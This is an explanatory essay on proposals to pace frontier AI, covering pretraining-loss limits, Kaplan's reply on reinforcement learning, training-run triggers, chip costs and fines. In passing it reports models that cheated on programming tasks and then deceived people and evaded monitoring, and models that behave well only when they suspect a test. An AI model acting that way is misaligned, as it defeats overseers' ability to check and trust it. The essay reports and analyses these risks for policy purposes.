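Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman described limits that could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grow. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal has no final ceiling, but a temporary limit could last for years if the milestone for raising it were demanding and someone other than the developer judged whether it had been passed. OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle how demanding the milestone would be or who would judge it.

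Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each have a total penalty of 1,000 nats on the same passage. If one company splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit on loss per token. Regulators could avoid this problem by dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead.

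Even OpenAI's curve may not be consistent. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change, and that it measured the loss on a small amount of text. He doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, though the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it might.

A developer could also cheat by making a capable model score badly on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite the first time a Z comes up. Inspectors would easily catch that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective and could claim a scientific reason for it. Larsen and colleagues think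 inspectors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

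Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's models. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, adds GPT-4.5 and o3 to the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Scores on the same index rose from 130 to 140 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

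Kaplan also worried that once labs reached the limit, they would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, although it has alignment problems of its own, and could use the wait to find better ways to pretrain (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). On the reinforcement learning risk, 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

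Larsen and colleagues also raise the second danger. If a lab keeps discovering better methods that it is not allowed to use in a full-size run, the unused progress builds up, and a company that broke the agreement or a thief who stole the methods could catch up very quickly. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems within the limit.

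They would adopt the proposal anyway, because limiting one source of progress still slows progress, and the industry could add other limits later. They probably have the stronger argument, because Kaplan's clearest examples predate the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, and a limit would now restrain a major source of new abilities.

 Neither company is neutral here. A limit per token would reach Anthropic first, and a limit on reinforcement learning might cost OpenAI more.

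### What each trigger would catch

A rule that applies before a training run needs a trigger. The main candidates are the run's planned compute, its forecast loss, the previous model's abilities, and a standard for the lab's own security and alignment work.

| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Very large runs | Efficient models and gains from later training | Paperwork, and delays for large but harmless models |
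| Forecast loss | Larger runs and better pretraining methods | Reinforcement learning, and which abilities will appear | Shared test text and inspectors who can read training code |
| Previous model's abilities | Known dangers that are already close | Sudden jumps and abilities that nobody tests for | Long and expensive testing |
| Security and alignment standards | Weak protection, whatever the model can do | Dangers that the standard did not anticipate | Work on safeguards, and disputes about when they are good enough |

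Compute is the easiest measure to check, but it is becoming a worse guide to ability. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's partner on the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less. Some were the most capable models in the world when they were released. A rule that started at 10^26 operations could miss them, unless later training raised their totals above that threshold.

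In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining has since begun to produce gains again, but the objection holds because much of a model's ability now comes from other sources. Compute still works as a first filter. The EU uses it to decide which developers have extra duties, so a harmless model above the compute threshold can still go ahead, though its developer must do some testing and paperwork.

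Before a training run, the most direct evidence of how dangerous the new model could be is what the previous model can do. If the previous model could almost carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, its developer should expect the next one to succeed, and can prepare. This kind of forecast is least reliable for new kinds of abilities.

A large advantage of a standard for security and alignment is that developers can apply it without forecasting the new model. Anthropic's delay is an example of this approach. Its weakness is that the developer can declare itself satisfied. Published measurements would help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some candidates: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well staff can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. For instance, a rule might forbid a new run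 until the company monitored a set share of its agents' actions. The rule could also let outside evaluators check the figure.

### Before the run or after it starts

The risk of theft is the clearest reason to set safety conditions before pretraining. A run produces saved copies of the model within days, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. If a company improves its security halfway through, it protects only the copies that have not already been stolen.

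Some safety decisions also have to be made when the run is designed. For example, a team that wants to keep instructions for making biological weapons out of the training text has to remove them before the model is trained on them. OpenAI found the filtering bug in GPT-3's training text too late to retrain, though that bug affected only test scores. Stopping also gets harder as a run goes on, because the company has more to lose and the staff have put months of work into it.

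Checking later gives better evidence, because engineers can test a saved copy of the model, whereas before the run they have only forecasts and older models. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from training after pretraining, so there is also time to test it before anyone gives it access to important systems. A safety condition set before pretraining could also hold up a harmless model while a less careful rival went ahead. Judging by Lifland's figures, delaying a new model's use in AI research would probably do more to slow dangerous capabilities than delaying the start of its training.

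This case depends on the tests being reliable. Pachocki expects that as the loss falls, models will more often recognize when they are being tested, and current methods of auditing their alignment will work less well. A model could pass every check made during training by behaving well only when it suspects a test. That is a reason to set up monitoring and security before the run, in forms that do not depend on the model's cooperation, though it does not make a forecast more reliable than a test.

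### When the chips are already paid for

Labs now commit to chips a year or two before using them, so a safety condition checked at the start of a training run comes after most of the money is committed. Amodei puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at $10–15 billion a year, so leaving one gigawatt idle for six weeks would cost $1.2–1.7 billion. Few executives would willingly accept that cost to meet a condition they had set themselves.

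But a lab can use the chips in the meantime to serve customers, run smaller experiments or continue training existing models. This makes a gate much easier to obey but less effective at slowing progress, since some of those uses improve the next model. Anthropic's delay probably shows both effects. The company could bear the delay because it had other work for its machines, and the delay gained only a few days because much of that work was research.

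Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News. This suggests that a delay of this length does not worry shareholders, although one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had been listed for less than two weeks. A year's delay might worry them if lenders and suppliers were expecting payment from the new model's revenue.

When a safety condition is expensive to meet, a company will probably comply only if someone outside it enforces the condition with a large enough penalty. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating SB 53, less than a thousandth of what the idle gigawatt would cost. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, about the same as the cost of waiting. Amodei's proposal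 would let the government forbid the run.

Lawsuits are another possible source of pressure. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with safety laws. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because companies' incentives don't match the public's. Courts also act only after the harm, when the training run is long over.

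Lawmakers could set some conditions earlier, when a company orders its data center. Guarded buildings, separate networks and tamper-resistant hardware are easier to include in the plans than to add to a cluster that is ready to train. A developer that had already met such conditions would have less reason to oppose a safety check at the start of the run, because fewer of its chips would sit idle while builders finished the work.
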